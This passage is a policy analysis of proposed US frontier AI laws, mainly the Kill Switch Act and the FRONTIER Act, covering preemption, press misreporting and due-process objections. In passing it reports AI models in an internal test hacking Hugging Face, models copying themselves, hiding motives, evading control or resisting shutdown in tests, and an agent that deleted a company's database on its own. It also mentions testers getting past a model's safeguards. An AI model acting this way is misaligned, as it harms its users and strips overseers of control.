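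For three years, it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let states regulate how people use them. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the bill would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. Her office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call pointed out that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

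Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, criticized the draft, calling federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more members from each party. The Kill Switch Act was introduced the same day. Obernolte and Lieu had led the House AI task force together in the last Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracker's record from September, shows no action on the bill after the House sent it to two committees.

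The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three groups and adds duties for each. The thresholds and duties below come from the bill's text (Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
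| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its risk controls, with a report at least every six months |

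Because these tests apply to the developer rather than to sales of a particular product, the bill would cover an established company's new model from the first day, and even during training. The Kill Switch Act might take months to cover the same model, which is why Mowshowitz criticized its revenue test.

The licensed outside bodies are the most unusual part. Each would have to judge whether a company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. It is hard to see how anyone could measure either with much confidence. But these bodies would see unredacted records and could examine models used only inside the company, so they might notice problems that a regulator waiting for incident reports would miss. A body that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

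### A second kill switch, at the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce powers very similar to those the Kill Switch Act would give DHS. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

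The harm in question is much larger than the 10 deaths or $100 million in Lieu's bill, but it need not have happened yet. This is closer to the power that Carson, Chaudhry and Leahy described when they endorsed the bill. It is also closer to Clark's brake pedal, because a Commerce order could halt a model's development.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The company would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too immediate. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order.

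These limits should appeal to companies, but the court rules and penalties are harsh. Unless a company had a constitutional claim, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a model could be offline for weeks without a judge looking at the reasons. The maximum fine for defying an order is $10 million a day, half the $20 million Lieu's bill would allow. But anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, which might deter executives who would be willing to let their company pay the larger fine.

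The official summary from Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), mentions no duty to keep a working off switch. In principle, the two bills could complement each other. Lieu's would make companies build the switch, and Obernolte and Trahan's would determine when the government can use it.

As written, however, the bills would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders. A company could challenge in court any order that broke this rule.

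If both bills passed unchanged, DHS might still be able to act after an incident that killed 20 people, or one in which a model hid a capability without putting anyone in immediate danger. But it would probably have to leave a threat to thousands of people to Commerce. This odd division of work suggests that neither pair of sponsors wrote their bill with the other bill in mind. The same clause would probably stop an administration from using export law again, as it did in the June directive, if its real reason was fear of an imminent catastrophe. That may be one of the most attractive parts of the bill to a company that remembers the directive.

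### State laws and the bill's backers

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate people and businesses that use AI, decide what AI their own agencies buy, and pass laws that apply to everyone. According to the official summary, the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

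The sponsors correctly describe the change as a narrowing, but it also removes the three-year limit. Neither the preemption section nor the summary gives an end date, so the override would last until Congress changed it. A state law requiring an off switch does not obviously fall into any of the three areas. California could perhaps bring back the shutdown duty from SB 1047 while losing much of SB 53, which is surely not what most companies want from a national standard.

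*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, promotes the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". TechNet sounded interested but did not endorse the bill. Its president, Linda Moore, said America needs a federal framework for national security risks, called the June proposal "a constructive starting point" and said she looked forward to working with the sponsors.

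Most of the named support came from outside AI companies and their trade associations. *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise from the week after the bill's introduction, compiled by Lori Trahan's office, quotes think tanks and AI safety groups but no AI developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also liked the bill, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The concern is reasonable, since the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules and the preemption section has no such delay. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also backed the bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

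A sponsor picks the quotes in a list like this, so it is a poor guide to how many people disliked the bill. It is better evidence of whether companies supported it, because Trahan would have had every reason to say so if OpenAI or Google had publicly endorsed it that week. The FRONTIER Act offers companies more than Lieu's bill does, but that doesn't mean they backed it.

### The Senate draft

Companies most clearly supported the Senate talks on a draft AI bill. Reuters reported on the draft on 11 September, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal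 court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

Nobody had published a text, and Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. A power to block releases would be stronger than anything in the Kill Switch Act, but the government might rarely have grounds to use it if the companies ran the tests themselves.

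OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, according to Semafor's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). Anthropic was sceptical, along with Democrats and AI safety groups, who said the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself. So two of the companies most likely to be affected disagreed about the Senate's main AI bill, as they had about SB 1047. The terms were still changing, so OpenAI's support for the talks does not show that it accepted the power to block a release.

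The bill seemed to have a chance of passing for a few days. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported progress on 10 September. A day later, her *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described disputes over how far to go, though she still thought the bill was the most likely route to a law this year. That weekend, several AI chief executives appeared to agree on the need for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described such warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". But a general call for regulation commits a company to little until there is a text to support or oppose.

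By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee unveiled her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), which probably didn't make a quick deal with Cruz any easier.

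### Lieu's offer to industry

On 9 November, while pressing for a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the session ends, Lieu asked the companies whether they wanted the federal government to regulate or "50 states to do it", Broadband Breakfast reports. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". But he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond the federal standard.

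The Kill Switch Act has no preemption clause, so if it passed, companies would have a federal shutdown duty in addition to every state law they have now, rather than the choice Lieu described. A federal law might make some states less eager to write their own, but companies could not rely on that and would still have to check what each state had added to the federal rules. Lieu's appeal makes more sense as an opening offer for the broader testing and disclosure bill he is drafting.

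The FRONTIER Act has since moved closer to his position. On 19 November, the day after Lieu's election as caucus chair, Trahan published a new summary of her bill, in which it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one and keep the more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". She had not published matching bill text by the end of the month. The timing may be a coincidence, but Democrats had just won the House, and a Democratic sponsor had less need to compromise on state laws. The change would also make the bill much less appealing to companies that want one national rule.

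Lieu was due to discuss AI policy on 1 December at a Broadband Breakfast conference in Washington, shortly before a panel on preemption, but it is unclear whether he said anything new there about the bill or the companies. His timetable looks very optimistic. Kennedy, whose own kill switch bill would leave the companies in control, said in September that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). If Cruz revives the Senate talks, Lieu's bill will also have to compete with them for time in the same few weeks.

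## How the press reported the bill in the United States and abroad

The AI companies did not comment in the first week, so reporters' two main sources were the text of the bill and the sponsors' announcement. Many seem to have relied more on the announcement. They usually identified the companies and models the bill would cover correctly, but often misreported when the government could use the power it would gain.

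### The first reports

Politico saw the text before any other outlet and published its story on 23 July, the day the bill was introduced. The story opened with the power DHS would get over models "that the government deems too dangerous", linked the bill to the OpenAI hack and quoted only the two sponsors. It ended by citing a 22 July Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

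Other outlets soon repeated much of this. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news report that Lieu's office reposted, credited Politico four times, named the same two supporting groups and ended with the same item about Rubio. It also said that the House was "set to consider" the bill, which was optimistic.

Reuters also led with DHS. In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) reported that officials could order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Other outlets republish Reuters stories. A radio station in South Dakota ran this one, and Hiru News in Sri Lanka published almost identical text.

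A second Reuters story that day, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), covered the bill as part of a wider response to the hack. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation, but the story gives no White House view of the bill. It quotes Senator Warner, who had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Warner said that the hack was "precisely why we need secure testing". His argument supports that proposal rather than the Kill Switch Act, which requires no tests.

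Roll Call, which covers Congress, was the only one of the Washington outlets to explain how an export rule about foreigners had led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. Nextgov, which covers government technology, treated the bill mainly as a cybersecurity measure. It described the hack as "ChatGPT's automated attack", which is misleading because ChatGPT is a public product and the attack came from models in an internal test, one of them unreleased.

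Semafor focused more on whether a kill switch would work. Its short item on 24 July warned that clever models know they might be switched off and can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that they "have already been caught trying all three". Chaudhry's statement for the Future of Life Institute describes two of these behaviours as occurring in controlled tests, a detail Semafor left out. Whether a switch would work is still a good question, and the bill only partly answers it. A model that resisted shutdown would cause a covered incident, so DHS could issue an order to the company, but the company's off switch might have just failed.

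In the technology press, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of continuity for businesses that use the models. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

### Coverage outside the United States

The BBC covered the bill the day it was introduced, in the story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. It described the bill as a way for the government to turn off AI tools quickly if they "may threaten the public", and added background that foreign readers might lack, such as the Pentagon's agreements with Google, OpenAI and other companies to make the US military an "AI-first" force. The BBC was also one of the few outlets to report asking OpenAI and Anthropic for comment.

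DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a question-and-answer piece from Germany's international broadcaster, was published a day later and is more sceptical than most of the American reports. It notes that models may one day be able to bypass a kill switch, and that even if the bill became law, the system would depend on the cooperation of for-profit companies. It also mentions claims that the hack was a publicity stunt for Hugging Face, and rightly calls them unsubstantiated.

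DW's account of the bill's reach is confusing. It says the sponsors want DHS to be able to order a shutdown "in an incident like what happened this week", but doesn't mention that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing. A few paragraphs later, it says that "that mechanism" would not stop a product in testing. The phrase could refer to either the kill switch or the companies' voluntary agreements to show new models to the government.

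The Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera published a similar explainer, *What is the AI Kill Switch Act proposed in the US*. In Canada, Hemmadi (2026) wrote a short briefing, *U.S. Congress members propose an ‘AI kill switch’*, for the business site The Logic. In Cyprus, Politis' *US Lawmakers Propose AI ‘Kill Switch’* followed the BBC's account closely.

Reports in Chinese or Japanese are hard to find, and it is unclear how newspapers in India, France and Germany treated the bill. Thin coverage would not be surprising, since most bills in Congress never become law and this one had a single cosponsor at the time.

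### Where the reports and the text differ

The most common mistake was about when DHS can issue an order. Under the House draft, it can do so only after a covered incident has occurred. But Politico described the power as covering models the government considers too dangerous, Rozen described it as covering models that put life at risk, and Al Jazeera models that "pose a catastrophic risk". SiliconANGLE (2026) gave two versions within a few lines, one in which the model had "demonstrably gone rogue" and another in which officials only had to believe that it might cause catastrophic harm. Many readers must have concluded that DHS could switch off a model simply for being dangerous.

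The sponsors deserve most of the blame for the unclear reporting of when the bill's shutdown power applies. Their announcement describes a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Rep. Ted Lieu still described it that way in a CNBC interview on 6 August, which his office reposted. He said that if a finished model "might have some sort of really bad catastrophic risk", the company or the government had to be able to shut it down. Politico listed the actual triggers further down its story. The trade publication Virtualization & Cloud Review described the timing most clearly. Its *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) says that DHS could act after determining that an incident "had occurred".

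Virtualization & Cloud Review was also unusual in noticing that the draft was dated before the first public report of the breach, but it wrongly stated in its headline that the sponsors introduced the bill before the breach. They introduced it a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

Several other mistakes affect what a reader would think the bill does:

| Outlet | What it reported | What the draft provides |
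|---|---|---|
| Reuters (Rozen) | Loss of control means a "risky action" the developer did not intend | The model must pursue an unintended goal, whether or not it is risky |
| Al Jazeera | The unintended action must also create a risk of catastrophic harm | No such condition |
| Nextgov | The commerce secretary and the intelligence director could order a shutdown too | DHS must consult them, but only DHS gives the order |
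| Roll Call | CISA would decide which incidents count | Congress defines them in the law |
| Washington Examiner | Penalties of up to $20 million per violation | Up to $20 million per day, and only for breaches of the emergency-order rules |
| FindLaw (Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*) | Any threat to national security would qualify | Four kinds of incident, none defined by national security |

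Reuters and Al Jazeera made the bill sound narrower than it is, while FindLaw, a website that explains the law to the public, made it sound much broader by suggesting that any national security threat could justify an order. Under that reading, DHS could plausibly have used the power over the weak safeguards that worried officials in June, even without an incident. The article does not explain where this trigger comes from. The source may be the part of the draft that tells DHS to consider national security when it updates the definitions of covered companies and models, but that part affects who is covered and does not create another ground for an order.

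Yona also reported that a company would be covered if it had either enough revenue or an expensive enough model, but the draft requires both. The difference matters most for new models, since under Yona's version a costly model would be covered before it had earned anything. Mowshowitz would presumably prefer that version to the draft.

Other outlets besides the Washington Examiner had trouble reporting the fines. Politico and FindLaw gave only the $20 million daily maximum, without saying that the maximum for most violations is $2 million. Roll Call and The Next Web gave both figures. So did *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), another news report that Lieu's office reposted. That report is probably the most complete account from the first day.

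Even these reports simplified the higher fine, describing it as the penalty for defying a shutdown order. In the U.S. House of Representatives draft, it applies to any violation of the subsection on emergency orders, including the duty to preserve the model's weights. A company that shut its model down promptly but deleted the weights could apparently face the same maximum fine as one that refused to shut it down.

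### Whom the reporters quoted

Lieu and Moran dominated the coverage. Politico, Roll Call, the BBC and The Next Web all quoted Moran's sentence about "stewardship" from the announcement. Most outlets also took Lieu's words from the announcement, but Reuters quoted one of his posts on X.

Among the endorsers, reporters mostly quoted Carson and Steinhauser. Roll Call quoted both, and Nextgov quoted Carson. Both outlets left out the sentence in which Carson wrongly said the government could act on a "credible risk". Al Jazeera quoted Steinhauser as saying that Congress "must act quickly". The wording in the announcement is "should act swiftly", and the rest of the sentence also differs slightly. He may have given Al Jazeera a separate statement, but it seems more likely that the outlet put a paraphrase in quotation marks.

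Reporters hardly mentioned Leahy or Chaudhry. This made the bill's supporters look more moderate than they are, because Leahy was the one who raised human extinction and Chaudhry the one who said that models had tried to escape shutdown in tests. Reporters also left out the Future of Life Institute almost entirely, because of the mistake in the sponsors' list of supporters. The BBC copied the list and reported that a group called "AI and National Security Lead" backed the bill. Lieu's office, which had made the error, then reposted the BBC story. PYMNTS named the institute correctly.

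None of the stories by Politico, Reuters, Roll Call, Nextgov, the BBC, DW or Al Jazeera quotes a critic of the bill or includes a comment from DHS or CISA, which would have to run the system. The Next Web mentioned critics who feared that a shutdown power could become a political weapon, but did not name any. This is partly because the announcement included statements from advocacy groups, while opponents had only just seen the text. Reporters could still have called a lawyer or a security researcher, but few seem to have done so.

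News coverage in the first week reported who wrote the bill, that it covered only very large companies and expensive models, that DHS could order a shutdown, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Readers probably would have missed two important limits, the exemption for testing and the exclusion of open-weight models. The Next Web reported the exemption and that the hack began during a test, but did not connect the two. Broadband Breakfast put those facts next to each other in late November. The exclusion of open-weight models became clearer when Lieu told CNBC about it two weeks after the bill's introduction.

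### Editorials and opinion columns

Most opinion pieces on the bill ran in conservative outlets and specialist publications. The Washington Post does not appear to have published an editorial on it, and it is unclear whether The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal did.

Critics of the bill responded quickly. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026), published on 24 July by the conservative site Townhall, said in its headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". *Congress Wants a Kill Switch for Rogue AI* (Dragu, 2026), published the same day by the conservative magazine The New American, also led with the power the bill would give the federal government. On 29 July the Washington Examiner, which had reported the bill as news, ran an opinion article against it, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). An opinion article in CyberScoop,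 a cybersecurity news site, urged Congress to reject the bill, arguing that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure.

The opinion article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted on 6 August supported the bill but repeated the news reports' mistake about timing by calling the bill a response to an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event". Fox News published Lieu's *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) in mid-August. Fox was a sensible choice for a Democrat who needs Republican votes, and Lieu introduced Moran as a conservative and himself as a progressive. He, too, wrote that DHS could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

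The legal site Lawfare published its analysis later, on 20 October. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes kill switch proposals for leaving so much unclear, including who makes the decision and what exactly gets shut off.

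## The objection that Homeland Security would hold too much power

The bill's earliest critics objected to the power it would give DHS. Charles and Dragu did so in conservative outlets the day after Lieu and Moran introduced it, and two legal writers raised the same worry more carefully in October. The draft partly addresses the objection, since DHS could act only after a specific kind of incident and a court could review the order. But it doesn't specify how sure DHS must be or how long an order can last.

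### Who decides, what goes off and when

Writing in Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off, and what would justify using it. They also note that after the summer's incidents, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half said development should pause. People that worried will probably support almost any off switch, so Congress can't count on voters to notice how a particular one works.

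The draft would concentrate almost every role in one department. DHS would determine that an incident had occurred, choose the action, rule on the company's request for reconsideration, check that the company had complied and, after a hearing, set the fine. US agencies often combine roles like these, but they rarely use them to take a company's main product away from every customer overnight. The Secretary must consult two other officials, but the president can dismiss all three, so the consultation would probably not restrain a president who wanted an order issued.

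The draft is less clear about what an order could shut off. It says that the action "may include" any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out. Lawyers usually read "include" as introducing examples, so DHS could argue that it may also order something else, such as retraining the model. Companies often sell one underlying model in several versions, and the draft does not say whether an incident involving one version would justify shutting down the rest.

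One of the four actions, suspending a particular account, user or "use pattern", has had very little attention. After a covered incident, DHS could apparently order a company to cut off one person for even a minor breach of the company's terms of service. DHS also runs immigration enforcement, so some users might reasonably worry about being suspended. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out unrelated suspensions, but the draft gives the suspended person no way to challenge an order as disproportionate.

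DHS may act only after a covered incident has occurred, but this limit is weak because the threshold for an incident is low. Lieu's own example is an agent that deleted a software company's database in April. In the fuller version that Lieu quotes, the agent said it had decided on its own to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials and should have asked first. If a covered model powered that agent, DHS could argue that the model had pursued a goal its operator did not intend. That would give DHS grounds for an order against the model's supplier, and only the proportionality requirement would prevent a drastic one.

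### The limited-government case

Charles's Townhall article is more careful than its headline, which refers to a shutdown "on a whim". The headline is inaccurate because the power depends on one of four kinds of incident, all of which the article lists. The article also gives both levels of fine and mentions the Trump administration's argument that onerous restrictions could make American companies less competitive.

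Dragu's article introduces the bill as a power over models "that can cause catastrophic harm". The phrase comes from the sponsors, who presumably chose it to make the bill sound serious and limited to extreme cases. To a reader who distrusts the federal government, the phrase sounds worse than the bill's actual text, because it suggests that officials could use the power on any model they predicted would be dangerous.

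The "whim" charge is stronger when it rests on the breadth of the definitions. If loss of control covers any pursuit of an unintended goal, widely used models may produce covered incidents all the time, most of them trivial. A Secretary who wanted to act against a company would then usually have a real incident to point to, and could ignore similar incidents at other companies because the draft does not require similar cases to be treated alike. The companies would supply the evidence themselves, since they must report each covered incident within 15 days. A company on bad terms with the administration might decide that an honest report was riskier than a fine of up to $2 million a day.

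The fullest limited-government argument comes from the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which is about the June export directive, not the bill. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, complained that the Commerce Department had acted on a third party's claim, without notice or published criteria. It said that the method used to bypass Anthropic's safeguards also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet the government put no controls on that model. R Street's main fear was that once one administration had used a power this way, any later one could use it against a company that "becomes inconvenient", without showing that anyone came to harm.

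The bill would partly address this objection by putting criteria into law, and a third party's warning would not be enough without an incident. But DHS could give an order without warning the company first, and it would not have to show actual harm in cases of concealment or loss of control. R Street wants rules that are "durable and predictable", so in principle a tighter kill switch law might satisfy it.

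The institute does not appear to have commented on H.R. 9917, however. One of its analysts, Adam Thierer, has been hostile to this kind of regulation. He accused Anthropic of "inviting far-reaching controls of frontier models", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### Civil-liberties groups and the speech argument

Civil-liberties groups, which might be expected to oppose the bill, have been quiet. As of early December 2026, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, appear to have said nothing about it. It is unclear whether the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology or the Electronic Privacy Information Center has taken a position.

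FIRE and the Cato Institute have made a more general argument that they could use against the bill. In a post about AI legislation and the June shutdown, Cato said "AI tools are speech" because they represent the views and choices of their developers. FIRE says a chatbot has no rights of its own, but the First Amendment protects the developer who designed it and the users who write prompts. On this view, a shutdown order would stop a great deal of lawful speech before any judge had reviewed it. American courts are very reluctant to allow that.

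The argument is probably weak against a complete shutdown after a serious incident, because DHS would be responding to something the system did, regardless of what it had been saying. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, even though this also stopped the sale of books. But if DHS ordered a company to block a "use pattern", it might well have to describe the pattern by what people were asking about, which would look much more like censorship.

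The other obvious objection is that the bill may deny companies due process. The government normally has to hear from a company before taking its property, but in emergencies the courts have let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908, the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize rotten poultry on those terms. This supports Lieu's comparison with food recalls, but the bill's constitutionality could depend on how good the later hearing is. The draft guarantees the company a hearing only if DHS tries to fine it, though the company can petition the Secretary in writing and then go to court.

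### How a company could challenge an order

Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a company has 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. Separately, the company has 60 days from the order to petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies.

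| Time since the order | What happens | Maximum fine if the company has defied the order throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Last chance to ask DHS to reconsider | $40 million |
| 7 days | Latest date for an answer from DHS | $140 million |
| 60 days | Last chance to petition the court | $1.2 billion |

The $140 million is the most a company would risk by keeping its model running through the whole reconsideration process. The company would not have to pay it that week, because it could have a hearing first. It could shorten the wait by petitioning in the first hour, but it would then have very little time to find out what had gone wrong. The draft does not say what would happen to the fines if a court later struck down the order.

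A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from the model would lose more money by obeying a shutdown order than by paying the fines. This supports Mowshowitz's doubts about whether the fines are large enough. It also means that the largest companies would have the most to lose from a mistaken order, for which the draft offers no compensation.

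Treating DHS's silence as a refusal helps the company by preventing DHS from stalling. After seven days at most, the company has an answer that it can take to court. But DHS never has to explain why it rejected the company's arguments, so the judges might have only the original determination to examine.

The company could file in the D.C. Circuit on the day of the order, without first asking DHS to reconsider. If it does both, the court may make it wait, because federal courts often treat an agency's decision as unfinished while the same party is asking the agency to change it. A company confident of its legal case might do better to go straight to court, while one that thought DHS had misunderstood the facts might prefer to ask for reconsideration first.

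The draft says that a petition to the Secretary does not pause an order, but it leaves alone the power appeals courts normally have to suspend an agency's order while they review it. To get a suspension, a company generally has to show that it is likely to win its case and that waiting would do it irreparable harm. The harm should be easy to show when a company's main product is offline, but it would be much harder to show within a few days that DHS was wrong about a technical incident, particularly if the government's evidence was classified.

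Lieu's bill would give companies easier access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act, which would delay most court challenges. But the FRONTIER Act is more favorable to them on almost everything else they would want to argue in court.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred, but it does not set a standard of proof, such as more likely than not, beyond serious doubt, or reasonable suspicion. If the final law does not set one either, judges would probably use their usual test for agency decisions, which is roughly whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence the agency had. They tend to defer to the agency when they apply that test to national security. They would defer less on what the law means, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. So a company might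 have a better chance of arguing that an event was not a "loss-of-control scenario" than that it did not happen.

The June dispute shows why the standard matters. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article published three days after the directive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got past the model's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said that the tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The accounts conflict on how serious the problem was. If a similar disagreement arose over a covered incident under the draft, the Secretary would make the initial decision, but the draft doesn't specify what the Secretary should do if the evidence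 is evenly balanced.

The lack of an end date for orders may be an even bigger problem. The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but the draft does not require a review or specify what a company must do to get its model back. A company that finds and fixes the fault in the third month will have missed both the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration and the 60-day deadline for going to court. It could still ask DHS to lift the order, and perhaps sue if DHS refused, but the draft gives it no right to an answer.

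The proportionality rule might help a little here. It refers to the "immediacy" of the incident, and an incident that is over and will not recur is no longer immediate. A court could therefore decide that an order lawful in its first week had become unlawful by its twelfth. But the draft does not say so, and it would be simpler to copy the FRONTIER Act's renewable 90-day limit on final orders.

The June controls had no published end date either. They lasted nearly three weeks, and the administration lifted them after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, as Michael Aaron Cody recounts in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The company got its models back through private negotiation. The bill has no end date or procedure for lifting orders, so it would probably lead to more private negotiations, and an administration could ask for concessions unrelated to safety.

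Finally, the bill doesn't let users appeal. The company must notify them of an order, but only the company can ask for reconsideration or petition the D.C. Circuit. This matters less when DHS shuts down a whole model, because the company has a strong reason to contest the order. If DHS orders the company to suspend one customer, the company may decide that the customer isn't worth a dispute with its regulator.

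One benefit of the duty to notify users is that DHS could not keep an order secret for long. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description of the June directive because the government had not published it. Under the bill, users would at least know that an order existed, and Congress would receive the determination behind it. The public might still not learn the reasons, since the draft does not require DHS to publish them.

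### The government already acts without these rules

The best reply to this objection is that the government has already shut down a frontier model, with fewer safeguards than the bill would provide. Lieu makes this point in his opinion article, writing that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that in June there were no defined risk thresholds or graduated options.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said there was little procedure. The Commerce Department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible, but far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. He noted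 that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access because existing law did not clearly cover it.

He concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". He called the directive a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested technical facts. He wrote this almost six weeks before the Kill Switch Act appeared, so it is not an endorsement of the bill. The bill has the defined process he asked for, with deadlines and a court, but its standards are loose.

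Several other writers reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asked who gets to throw such a switch and on what evidence, and called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. Its author did not object to regulation itself, and had supported earlier attempts to put AI oversight "on a reviewable footing". On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States had neither a trusted process for evaluating models nor proportionate remedies for the problems it found. He said officials relied instead on emergency export controls and "closed-door pressure".

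The pressure may be the more important of the two, because companies can't appeal against it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes an administration that tells AI developers what it wants, and developers who comply because they fear something worse. He says that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, a restricted programme, and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. He expects such controls to accumulate one crisis at a time until the executive branch, and the intelligence agencies in particular, decide who may use the best AI. He wants Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one. He warns that Congress often gives the executive more power when it legislates in a panic, as it did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

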